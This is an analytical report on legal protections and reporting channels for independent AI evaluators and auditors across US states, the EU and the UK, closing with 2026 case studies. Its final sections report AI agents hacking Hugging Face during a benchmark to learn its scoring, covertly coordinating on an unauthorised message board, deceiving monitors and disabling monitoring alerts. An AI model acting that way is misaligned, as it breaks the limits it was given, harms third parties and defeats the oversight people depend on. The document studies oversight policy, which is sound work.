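Auditors who don't want to wait could use Illinois's public channel for critical safety incidents. As in California, officials may review reports from the public but don't have to, and the channel doesn't cover a dangerous test result or a broken framework. The developer may also impose confidentiality requirements on the auditor. Illinois law has no exception for reports to the state, so an auditor should ask the developer for one before signing an agreement.

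An auditor who finds a critical safety incident can send the developer the facts in writing without breaching confidentiality. If the facts are clear enough, the developer then has 72 hours, the same deadline as in New York, to report the incident to both the agency and the Attorney General.

### California's rules for auditors

California's governor signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. CIO Dive describes them as a framework for independent evaluation and audits, but companies are not required to undergo either.

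From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 prohibits anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" unless they have registered with California's Government Operations Agency. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), this is an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. That probably includes a review of whether a large developer followed its safety framework, because SB 53 requires it to do so. It probably doesn't include a test of whether a model can help make a weapon, because the test examines the model itself. An organisation such as METR might therefore have to register for only some of its work.

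A 2025 draft covered only audits that a state statute requires, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. SB 53 doesn't require any audits, so the draft would have affected frontier developers less.

Registered auditors must be independent of the company they audit. They can't audit their own work, and an individual can't seek a job with the company during the audit. A firm can't assign someone who worked for the company on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. Licensed accountants can meet these requirements by following their profession's standards.

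The auditor gives its report to the company. The report must include the results, suggested remedies where appropriate, and any important gaps in the auditor's access. AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. But auditors must keep the report and the evidence behind it for at least ten years, so the Attorney General could try to subpoena those records years later.

AB 1405 also leaves confidentiality to the contract. An earlier draft, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), banned auditors from disclosing a client's confidential information without written permission, with a few exceptions. One exception let them answer an official inquiry from a regulator, but none let them volunteer a warning. Legislators removed the whole clause. Auditors are better off without the ban, but the bill no longer clearly allows them to answer a regulator's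 questions.

SB 813 relates more closely to the work of outside evaluators. By 1 January 2028, the same agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Universities and nonprofits can apply. Verification organisations can accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but must stay free of those companies' control. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the law a "first-in-the-nation framework" for assessing AI safety risks.

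Each designated organisation must send the agency and the Legislature a yearly report on its own methods and any relevant changes to its governance or funding, according to the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The organisation has no duty to mention a dangerous model it finds.

Developers may still want these audits because, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court can treat an audit that followed the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. But a developer that wants an audit for use in court has little reason to hire the harshest auditor.

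### Complaints about auditors

The complaint channel that AB 1405 creates is for complaints about auditors. Any individual will be able to go online to report misconduct by a registered auditor. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. It must first give the auditor notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. If the auditor is a licensed accountant, the California Board of Accountancy investigates instead.

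An auditor can't use this channel to report a developer directly, but an auditor's employee might get the same information to the state by reporting the auditor. Suppose an employee finds that a developer released a model without a promised safeguard, and their manager deletes the finding to please the client. The employee could complain that the auditor failed to exercise independent judgment, and would have to explain what the manager deleted. The agency can share the complaint with other state agencies where enforcement requires it.

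AB 1405 prohibits the firm from blocking such a complaint or retaliating over it, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the firm broke the auditing rules. This protection doesn't help if the firm reported the finding properly and the developer ignored it, because the firm hasn't broken any auditing rule that the employee could report.

### How does a required audit differ from invited testing?

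*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the tests they invite. Auditors are in a stronger position under Illinois law, because the developer must give them all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and they must produce a report even if the results are embarrassing.

The law also sets the question the auditor must answer. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) criticises an audit of Pymetrics, a company that makes hiring software, because the company helped frame the questions. An Illinois developer can't limit the audit to its best-run safety programme, though it can write a vague framework that is easy to follow.

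But an invited evaluator may learn more about the model than an auditor. The Illinois law gives auditors a right to "materials" but no explicit right to access the model itself or a version with its safeguards switched off. The developer can also make auditors read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes. An auditor could confirm that the developer ran every test it promised without discovering that the tests were too easy.

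The quality of the audit is uncertain too. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Brundage and colleagues say the standards for this kind of work are still at an early stage. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks and largely trust what the company tells them, so they can't detect where its practices differ from its documents. The next level takes months and relies mainly on evidence the auditors gather themselves.

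An audit of whether a developer followed its framework seems to require at least the second of those levels, but the Illinois law doesn't specify a level. The paper's rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for the lowest level and $1 million or more for the next. A company with over $500 million in revenue can afford either, but it chooses the auditor and may prefer the cheaper, less thorough audit.

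### Should auditors have a duty to report?

The main argument for a duty to report is that auditors would no longer have to choose whether to report a client. An auditor who is allowed but not required to report has to weigh the danger against the loss of future work, and the client knows this. *Outsider Oversight* gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which feared losing the energy company Enron, a very lucrative client that paid it for both audits and consulting. If every auditor had the same duty to report, a developer would gain nothing by threatening to hire a different one.

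Confidentiality agreements usually allow disclosures that the law requires, so they would usually also allow a report that the auditor had a legal duty to make. A legal right to report could also allow disclosure if it overrode the contract, but the client could still pressure the auditor not to use it.

The main argument against requiring auditors to report is that developers would share less with them. Engineers might answer only the question an auditor asked, and lawyers might attend every interview. Some problems that the developer would have fixed quietly after a frank conversation might then stay hidden, including from the state.

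This objection is stronger for invited testing than for required audits. A developer that fears a report can stop inviting evaluators or give them only the finished chatbot. An Illinois developer has to hire an auditor and hand over the necessary documents, so it has fewer ways to avoid scrutiny. It therefore seems reasonable to start by making reporting a duty in required audits and leave invited evaluators with a protected right to report.

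A duty to report might also lead auditors to refuse the work. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) warns that very few people would conduct audits if their legal responsibility were too heavy, and suggests considering exemptions or insurance. The warning concerns auditors who take due care and still reach the wrong conclusion, but a duty to report would add to the same worry. An auditor who feared punishment for missing something might also report every minor fault.

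A narrow duty would avoid much of this. It could cover only serious dangers and violations, protect auditors who report in good faith, and give the developer a short time to act first. Auditors of listed companies in the United States already have a duty of this kind. Under section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, if a company's management fails to deal with a material illegal act, the auditor reports it to the board. The board then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission, and if it doesn't, the auditor must.

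A smaller change would be for Illinois to have auditors send their full reports directly to the state. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving regulators unredacted reports in some cases, and Illinois already exempts such reports from public records requests. Developers would have less reason to become guarded because they would know in advance what officials would see.

California might be able to give auditors a way to report without a new statute, because AB 1405 lets the Government Operations Agency adopt further standards of professional conduct for registered auditors. The agency could use that power to require audit contracts to allow reports to the Attorney General, though a developer might argue that a rule about reporting clients goes beyond professional conduct. Congress may also take up the question. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that would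 require large developers to hire auditors licensed and overseen by the federal government.

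## What protects an evaluator who reports?

EU law protects evaluators best, but mainly those with a legal connection to the EU, and organisations such as METR and Apollo Research are based in California and London. California's SB 53 protects some of a developer's employees but no contractors. New York protects individual contractors from retaliation, but not evaluation organisations.

An evaluator who reports a developer faces three threats. The developer may retaliate, such as by ending a testing contract. It may sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement. It may also claim that the report disclosed a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because the company keeps it secret. A law that protects against one of these threats may not protect against the others.

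### Whom does the EU Whistleblower Directive cover?

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), requires member states to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws. Article 87 of the AI Act, *Reporting of infringements and protection of reporting persons* (2024), applies the Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. According to Pingen, these reports qualify for protection from 2 August 2026.

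The Directive covers people who learned of a breach through their work. Its non-exhaustive list includes the self-employed and anyone "working under the supervision and direction of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers". An individual red teamer and an employee of an organisation that a developer pays for testing therefore both qualify.

Employees of an organisation that tests without payment have a good argument for protection too. The Directive covers breaches in any organisation that the reporter deals with through work, and doesn't require either organisation to pay the other. It also covers people whose work has ended, and people who learned of a breach while negotiating a contract. An evaluator who turns down an access agreement because of something the developer revealed in the negotiations can still report it.

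It is less clear whether the Directive protects researchers with only public access. A university researcher who tests chatbots for a living learns things through work, but the Directive defines a work-related context as one in which the person could suffer retaliation for reporting. A developer has little power over someone else's employee, though closing the researcher's account might count as retaliation. Someone who tests models as a hobby almost certainly falls outside the Directive.

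Only an individual can be a "reporting person", but the protection extends to legal entities that the reporter owns, works for or is otherwise connected to through work. If an employee of Apollo Research reports a developer and the developer cancels Apollo's contract in response, the cancellation is retaliation against a protected entity. If Apollo sends the same report in its own name, there may be no reporting person whose protection extends to Apollo. An organisation that writes to the AI Office should therefore also have a named employee sign the letter as an individual or, if eligible, submit the same report through the whistleblower tool.

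The Directive also protects colleagues who could suffer retaliation and people who help with the report. This matters for evaluators because a team usually produces a finding, and the developer may not know which member reported it.

### What does the reporter have to show?

To be protected, reporters need reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true when they reported it and that it concerned a breach the Directive covers. They keep their protection even if an investigation later finds no breach. They don't have to tell the developer first, and a report to an EU institution is treated the same as a report to a national authority. Anonymous reporters also keep their protection if the developer identifies them.

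The main difficulty for evaluators is that a report must concern a breach. The Directive defines a breach as conduct that is unlawful or that defeats "the object or the purpose" of the rules. The second part of that definition could cover a developer that technically runs a required test but designs it so that no model could fail. It doesn't clearly cover a dangerous ability that the developer has assessed and managed properly.

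The Directive covers potential breaches if they are very likely to occur. Suppose a developer tells its evaluators that it will release a model on Friday, and they know that it hasn't done any of the required testing for biological risks. They can report this before Friday. However, in their guide to the Directive and the AI Act, Koivula and Koch say it is uncertain whether risks that arise only from a developer's internal use of a model would qualify.

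Evaluators who want to publish need to meet stricter conditions. They can go public if they reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. They can also publish immediately if they reasonably believe that:

- the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest
- reporting to the authority would expose them to retaliation
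- the authority is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, for example because someone may destroy the evidence.

A plan to release a model that helps people make pathogens could be an imminent danger. But the Directive probably wouldn't protect publishing the test prompts, because it covers only what the reporter reasonably thinks is necessary to reveal the breach.

### What can't the developer do?

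The Directive prohibits any form of retaliation, including threats and attempts. Most of its examples concern employment, such as dismissal or a bad reference, but several fit evaluators:

- "early termination or cancellation of a contract for goods or services"
- loss of business or income
- damage to the person's reputation
- blacklisting across an industry.

Blacklisting is a serious danger for outside AI evaluators because only a few companies build the most capable models. The Directive's example of blacklisting requires a formal or informal industry-wide agreement, so it might not cover three developers that separately decide to avoid the same evaluator.

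Declining to renew a testing contract isn't on the list either, but the general definition of retaliation is broad enough to include it. The definition covers any act or omission that is prompted by a report and causes unjustified harm. It is harder to prove that the report was the reason for the decision. If a reporter suffers harm after reporting, the court must presume that it was retaliation, and the developer has to justify its decision. But this rule refers to harm "suffered by the reporting person", so a developer could argue that it doesn't apply when the contract was lost by the organisation rather than the employee who reported.

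The Directive is clearer about confidentiality agreements. Reporters don't violate any restriction on disclosure if they had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. No contract can waive this right, so a clause banning all contact with regulators wouldn't stop a protected report. The same rule applies to trade secrets. If the developer sues anyway, the reporter can ask the court to dismiss the case.

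The word "necessary" limits what the evaluator should send. If 30 pages of test logs show that a developer skipped a required evaluation, the evaluator can easily defend sending those pages, but not the other 3,000, which include details of the model's design. Evaluators can start with the shorter set and let officials ask for more. If the Commission opens proceedings, the developer's side may see documents that evaluators volunteered.

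The protection doesn't override the rules on classified information, so it is less useful to government testers. It also doesn't excuse a separate crime committed to get the reported information, such as breaking into the developer's servers.

### Does the Directive help evaluators outside the EU?

The Directive probably doesn't help most evaluators in the United States or the United Kingdom. According to Koivula and Koch, EU law must govern the professional relationship. They say people of any citizenship qualify if they are based in the EU under a foreign contract or based elsewhere under an EU employment contract.

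On that reading, a METR employee in California with a Californian contract can't rely on the Directive against a Californian developer. The employee can still use the AI Office's tool, but has to depend on anonymity for protection. Pingen described confidentiality as the main safeguard for everyone before August 2026, and it still is for evaluators outside Europe.

An organisation might gain some protection by giving the work to staff in the EU. If a METR employee in Berlin took part in a test and reported a breach, the employee would qualify for protection, and METR would be a connected legal entity. But a Californian court deciding a dispute over METR's contract might not apply German whistleblower law. An evaluation contract governed by the law of an EU country would be safer, if the developer agrees to it. Some developers may already use a European subsidiary for evaluation contracts.

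In the UK, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers from retaliation by their employer for reporting certain concerns. These include dangers to anyone's health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law, and breaches of foreign law. The Act also cancels any agreement between worker and employer that would prevent a protected disclosure. An employee of Apollo Research could therefore use it against Apollo, but not against a developer that sues under its own contract with Apollo. The UK hasn't designated the EU AI Office to receive reports, so a worker who writes to it has to meet stricter conditions. Staff of the UK's AI Security Institute lose protection if the disclosure is itself a crime, for example under the Official Secrets Act.

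Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* reports that Karl Koch, the founder of AIWI, sees a similar gap in the United States, where regulators accept tips from overseas but have limited power to protect the people who send them.

### Do national laws match the Directive?

Evaluators normally rely on national laws, which don't all match the Directive. Koivula and Koch report that every member state had adopted a law implementing the Directive by July 2025, but that the Commission hadn't confirmed the laws fully comply. In 2024 the Commission found that several countries needed to improve the range of breaches they covered and their measures against retaliation.

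An evaluator who reports a breach of the AI Act may also lack protection in some EU countries. An annex to the Directive lists the EU laws it covers, and the EU has usually added new laws by amending the Directive. The consolidated text of December 2024 names six amending acts, including the Digital Markets Act, but not the AI Act. Instead, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. If a country's whistleblower law protects only reports about a fixed list of EU laws, and the country hasn't added the AI Act, a developer could argue that the reporter has no protection. The reporter would reply that the AI Act is a regulation, so Article 87 applies without any national legislation. This seems the better argument, but an evaluator would have to risk a lawsuit to test it.

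Some countries protect more than the Directive requires. French law also covers threats to the public interest, so a French evaluator may be able to report a model's dangerous ability without identifying a breach of law. It can protect nonprofits that help a whistleblower, and people who learned of the problem outside work if they have personal knowledge of it. An evaluator who can choose between countries has good reason to consider France.

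The Directive gives people who report to EU institutions the same protection as people who report to national authorities. Koivula and Koch expected reports through national authorities to get the strongest protection, but they wrote before the AI Office opened its whistleblower tool. National authorities have to follow up on reports and forward those they can't handle, so an evaluator who has doubts about reporting to the AI Office could report to a national authority and ask it to forward the report, although this takes longer.

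### How contractors lost their protection in California

An earlier version of SB 53 would have solved much of this problem in California. That version, from July 2025, would have protected employees and contractors of large developers, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 53* (2025). It also had a clause for organisations that help a developer assess or manage catastrophic risk. The developer could not have used a contract to stop such an organisation, or its employees, from telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a catastrophic risk or a violation of the bill's transparency rules.

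That clause would have covered METR and Apollo Research almost exactly. It removed the threat of a confidentiality claim, even for reports of dangers that broke no law. It was weaker on retaliation because it didn't clearly prohibit a developer from ending an organisation's contract in response to a report.

The July version also required developers to disclose any limits they placed on what outside evaluators could tell the public or government officials. The enacted law only requires large developers to summarise the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A developer can therefore publish that an expert organisation tested its model without mentioning that it barred the organisation from speaking to regulators.

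In September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed "Removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that these provisions were rewritten between 2 and 5 September. The newspaper asked Senator Scott Wiener why he had accepted the late changes, and he said he couldn't recall the details.

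Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which sponsored the bill, explained to the newspaper that AI companies had worried about bad publicity and about insiders revealing trade secrets. He thought that protecting too many people would lead more of them to abuse the protection. The worry about trade secrets is reasonable, since an evaluator may work for several competing developers. But the July version protected reports to officials and the developer itself, not to newspapers or competitors. The governor's expert group had recommended protecting contractors and third parties. The Public Press also found that federal whistleblower laws cover contractors in the aviation, car and railway industries, which also have trade secrets.

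### What is left for evaluators in California?

As enacted, SB 53 protects only "covered employees", the developer's staff who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. They can tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report such a danger before any harm occurs. The Public Press describes them as mostly unprotected until then, but this seems to confuse the definition of an incident with the rule on what they can report.

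A covered employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court for a quick temporary order and recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action anyway. A contracted evaluator who runs the same tests and reports the same danger has none of these protections. LawAI notes that evaluation providers are unprotected even when they take part in a government investigation.

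California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, adds a little protection. It covers any employee who reports a suspected violation of state or federal law to a government agency, even if the employer didn't commit it. If a METR employee in California tells the Attorney General that a developer broke SB 53, METR can't lawfully fire them for it. The section doesn't stop the developer from ending METR's contract or suing METR. It also doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law, or of breaches of the EU's AI Act.

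Section 1102.5 does not cover independent contractors, but some people hired as contractors may legally be employees. LawAI suggests that those who work full time for one company on long contracts could argue this in court. California's employment test helps them because a company generally has to show that the work is outside its usual business. A developer may struggle to show that about red teaming if it tests every model before release. A virologist who advises ten companies for a few days each has a much weaker case.

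Even a successful claim may not deter a large developer. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower rules, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. The reporter can also sue for damages, which is the greater risk for the company.

Organisations have to rely on more general legal principles. American courts sometimes refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone who reported lawbreaking to the authorities, because enforcement would be against public policy. California also lets people and organisations ask a court to dismiss a weak lawsuit early if it concerns their statements to a government body. But the developer's case may not be weak if the evaluator clearly promised confidentiality in writing, and defending against the lawsuit could cost a small nonprofit a lot of money.

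A securities rule bars anyone from enforcing a confidentiality agreement to stop an individual from telling the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about a possible violation of securities law. The rule may help an evaluator if a developer hid a serious safety problem from investors, which might be such a violation. AIWI says American insiders who use the EU tool may qualify for SEC protection, but advises them to consult a lawyer first.

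### Does New York's labour law protect contractors?

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects individual independent contractors. Its definition of an employee includes a natural person who works as an independent contractor to further an employer's business and isn't an employer themselves. A virologist whom a developer hires to test a model meets this definition, but one with two paid assistants probably doesn't, because the assistants make the virologist an employer.

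Section 740 also covers more than California's law. A contractor can report a suspected violation of law or a practice that they reasonably believe is "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". For example, if a model gives expert-level help with a pathogen and the developer plans to release it without safeguards, the contractor can report the danger without showing that the release breaks a rule. Section 740 also doesn't have SB 53's requirement that the danger threaten 50 people.

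Before going to a public body, the contractor normally has to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the developer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. This isn't necessary if there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety, or if the contractor reasonably believes that the developer would destroy evidence or already knows about the problem and won't act. A dated message to the developer, which evaluators should send anyway, will usually meet this requirement.

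Contractors who suffer retaliation have two years to sue for lost pay and, in the worst cases, punitive damages. However, section 740 doesn't expressly cancel confidentiality agreements. A contractor could argue that being sued over a protected report is itself retaliation, but a court would have to agree.

Staff of evaluation organisations benefit much less. Section 740 protects reports about "an activity, policy or practice of the employer", and METR's employees work for METR, not for the developer. The organisation itself gets no protection because it isn't a natural person. The contractor also needs a real connection to New York, which a developer's registration with the DFS office may not provide. Section 740 lists only American public bodies, so a report to the AI Office probably doesn't count.

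### Trade secrets under US law

A federal law, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), protects individuals from trade-secret claims throughout the United States. They aren't liable under any federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret if they meet two conditions:

- they disclose it in confidence to a federal, state or local government official, or to a lawyer
- they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

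This immunity covers any individual, so both employees and contractors of evaluation organisations can use it. An organisation itself probably can't, so it should have an employee submit the confidential material personally, or give the material to its lawyer first.

The confidentiality requirement affects which channel to use. Cal OES accepts confidential reports, but New York's law doesn't require the DFS office to provide a confidential form for the public. An evaluator can ask that office how to send secret material before including any in a report. The immunity doesn't cover reports to the AI Office, because its officials work for the EU, not an American government.

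The second condition excludes some of the most important findings. A developer that releases a dangerous model may have broken no law if it described the risk honestly and followed its own framework. If an evaluator then sends the unpublished test results to the Attorney General, the developer could claim that the immunity doesn't cover the disclosure. A contractor in New York could be protected from retaliation for that report but not from a trade-secret claim over it.

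The immunity should apply to finding C because the trial contradicted the developer's safety claim, so the evaluators can reasonably suspect a false or misleading statement. The report needs to state that suspicion, because the developer could easily dispute the immunity if the report described only the danger.

The immunity covers trade-secret claims but not contract claims, so a developer can still sue for breach of the confidentiality agreement over the same documents. A contract with an individual employee or contractor that restricts trade secrets should mention the immunity. If it doesn't, the developer can't recover extra damages or legal fees from that person in a federal trade-secret case.

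Researchers with public access have less to fear from trade-secret claims, because a developer that lets millions of customers question a chatbot would struggle to argue that its answers are secret. The terms of service are a bigger problem for them.

### What do contracts and standards allow?

The few public statements about evaluation contracts suggest that developers keep considerable control. When OpenAI announced its network of red teamers in 2023, it warned that projects would often involve confidentiality agreements or stay confidential indefinitely. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that it had worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR added that its other published reports hadn't needed this approval. These statements concern publication and don't show whether the evaluators could have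 gone to a regulator.

The EU's Code of Practice goes further by requiring companies that sign it to give some independent evaluators free access to their released models. The companies must not take legal or technical action against those evaluators over their tests or published findings. The evaluators must follow rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing customers' data, and the company can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days. This safe harbour covers only evaluators whom the company accepts for this kind of access, not every researcher with an account. It also doesn't replace the confidentiality terms in a contract for testing before release.

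Evaluators can negotiate better protection in their contracts. A useful clause would let the organisation and its staff tell any public authority about a suspected violation or a serious danger to public safety, and would bar the developer from ending the contract because of such a report. It should name every recipient, including the scientific panel and the state offices. A developer's refusal to accept even a clause limited to confidential reports is a warning sign about the relationship. But a small organisation that needs access to the newest models may sign without the clause, so it makes sense for evaluators to agree on a common clause and all insist on it.

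### How could legislators close the gaps?

California could restore the July 2025 clause for organisations and add a ban on retaliation against them. Developers might respond, as they might to a duty to report, by inviting fewer evaluators, or only those they expected to stay quiet. Legislators could reduce that risk by also restoring the duty to disclose limits on what evaluators may tell officials, since the public could then see which tests were done under those limits.

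The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would protect contractors as well as employees. It covers reports of violations of federal law and of failures to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. People couldn't sign these rights away. The bill would give individual contractors across the country protection close to New York's. But like New York's law, it protects people from whoever pays them for their work, so it would apparently not stop a developer from cancelling an evaluation organisation's contract.

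Congress could also make a small change to the text of the trade-secret immunity so that it covers confidential reports of serious dangers. People reporting a danger would then not have to describe it as a suspected violation. A requirement of reasonable belief, which most whistleblower laws already have, would exclude most unfounded claims that a company's secrets are dangerous.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue researchers with public access over good-faith safety research, and not to close their accounts for it. Someone trying to get weapons advice can also claim to be a researcher. The paper suggests that independent bodies such as universities could vet researchers, or that companies could offer a fair appeal to people whose accounts they close.

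A company's voluntary promise can't protect researchers from prosecutors. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has had a policy of not charging people under the federal hacking law for good-faith security research, but it isn't clear that testing a chatbot for biological risks counts as security research. A statute could settle this and also bind companies that make no promise.

### Who has which protection?

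The columns on California and New York cover retaliation only. The EU column covers all three threats.

| Position | EU Whistleblower Directive | California labour law | New York, section 740 | US trade-secret immunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation organisation under contract | Only through an employee or other connected person who reports | None | None | Probably none |
| Employee of that organisation | Yes, for breaches, if EU law governs the relationship | Against their own employer only, for violations of state or federal law | Little, because the report must concern their own employer | Yes, for confidential reports of suspected violations to US officials |
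| Individual contractor | Yes, on the same conditions | None, unless a court treats them as an employee | Yes, for violations and serious dangers, if they have no employees | Yes, on the same conditions |
| Researcher with public access | Uncertain for professionals, almost certainly none for hobbyists | Against their own employer only, if they have one | Little, for the same reason as an organisation's employee | Available, but rarely needed |
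| UK government tester | Probably none; UK law protects some disclosures | None | None | Available for reports to US officials, but UK secrecy rules still apply |

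## Have outsiders used these channels, and what did regulators do?

Regulators have learned of outsiders' findings, but in the main cases of 2026 this was because someone published them or the developer passed them on. The most prominent enforcement action, California's suit against OpenAI, followed a disclosure by a company that had been attacked by OpenAI's agents. Public accounts of these cases don't mention an evaluator filing a report through an official channel. This is weak evidence that nobody did, because secrecy rules would hide most such reports.

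### What confidentiality hides

Cal OES keeps incident reports confidential. It will publish its first yearly totals in 2027, but these may not separate outsiders' reports from developers'. New York's law isn't yet in force.

In the EU, whistleblowers' reports are also confidential, and the scientific panel could have sent a qualified alert without the public knowing. But the panel had little time to do so in the first year of the rules for general-purpose models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts until its own enforcement powers began in August 2026. The Commission did not announce the panel until June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for ten of those twelve months.

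### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made an early public accusation under SB 53, relying on OpenAI's published documents. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its safety framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, OpenAI broke its own framework, which SB 53 prohibits.

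OpenAI replied that it needs these safeguards only if a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said its tests and experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

A clarification published on release day is weak evidence of what the framework meant before. If the clarification materially changed the framework, OpenAI had to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. Nathan Calvin of Encode, the group that sponsored SB 53, didn't think the original wording was ambiguous.

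The dispute also depends on how to measure long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted that it has no definitive test for this and relies on indirect ones. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. An organisation like METR could have provided much better evidence of the model's autonomy. A contracted evaluator might also have known whether the safeguards existed, which the Midas Project could only infer from what OpenAI had published.

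The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. It is unclear whether the Midas Project also sent the office a formal complaint. The state's November suit against OpenAI relies on other laws, and press accounts of it don't mention GPT-5.3-Codex. The office may have rejected the allegation, may never have examined it, or may still be investigating.

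Before the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had demanded all of The Midas Project's communications with journalists, lawmakers and former OpenAI employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. OpenAI said the demand was part of its legal dispute with Elon Musk. Given the timing, the demand wasn't retaliation for the complaint, but it shows that a developer can use unrelated litigation to seek a critic's correspondence, which could include an evaluator's emails to officials.

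### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well AI agents find and exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran the test internally, so outside evaluators had little chance to report the attack first.

Hugging Face, the victim, announced the intrusion on 16 July and later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. The next day, it announced that the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, as Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reported.

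European Commission officials said on 31 July that the developers OpenAI and Anthropic had told them privately about incidents before these became public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Anthropic had just announced that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. For OpenAI, this can only mean before it announced its own role, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, so the Commission probably had about a day's notice.

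#### Did any of the three laws require a report?

California has said that SB 53 didn't require a report of the attack, and New York's law wasn't yet in force. It isn't clear whether OpenAI reported the attack to Cal OES voluntarily.

The state's position is in slight tension with its own lawsuit. According to the Associated Press, California alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", which resembles the one kind of critical safety incident that requires no harm. The two positions can still be consistent, because the allegation concerns OpenAI's models generally and the definition of that kind of incident also requires a materially increased catastrophic risk.

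A later discovery may fit the definition better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If this behaviour also met the definition's other conditions, OpenAI had to tell Cal OES.

EU law may have required OpenAI to report the July attack. Hugging Face said the agents accessed only five customer datasets, so it would be hard to show serious harm to property. The Code of Practice's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches is a stronger basis for requiring a report. OpenAI's private warning would have met that deadline if it contained the required information. It is unclear from the officials' description whether the warning was a formal incident report or just a conversation.

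#### METR's investigation

METR published its findings about the attack on 26 August, the same day that OpenAI and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published reports. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR probably had OpenAI's cooperation, because it could hardly have established this without the company's records. OpenAI's spokesperson later said the company had commissioned and published an independent report, according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). He may have meant METR's report.

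The investigation gave regulators a second account of why the attack happened. Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were looking for material such as solutions to the test, but METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. If METR is right, hiding the solutions better would do little to prevent similar attacks.

Part of the investigation may have reached the Attorney General. In November, California alleged that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. That matches the figure in the August reports, but the state could have taken it from OpenAI's report or its own investigation. The Attorney General opened the state's investigation in September, after METR published, but the attack had already been in the news for weeks.

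#### What California did next

When California's Attorney General announced his September subpoena to OpenAI, he also invited information about "any similar cybersecurity incidents or risks" (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Because the invitation includes risks, evaluators could respond with a dangerous test result even if no incident had occurred.

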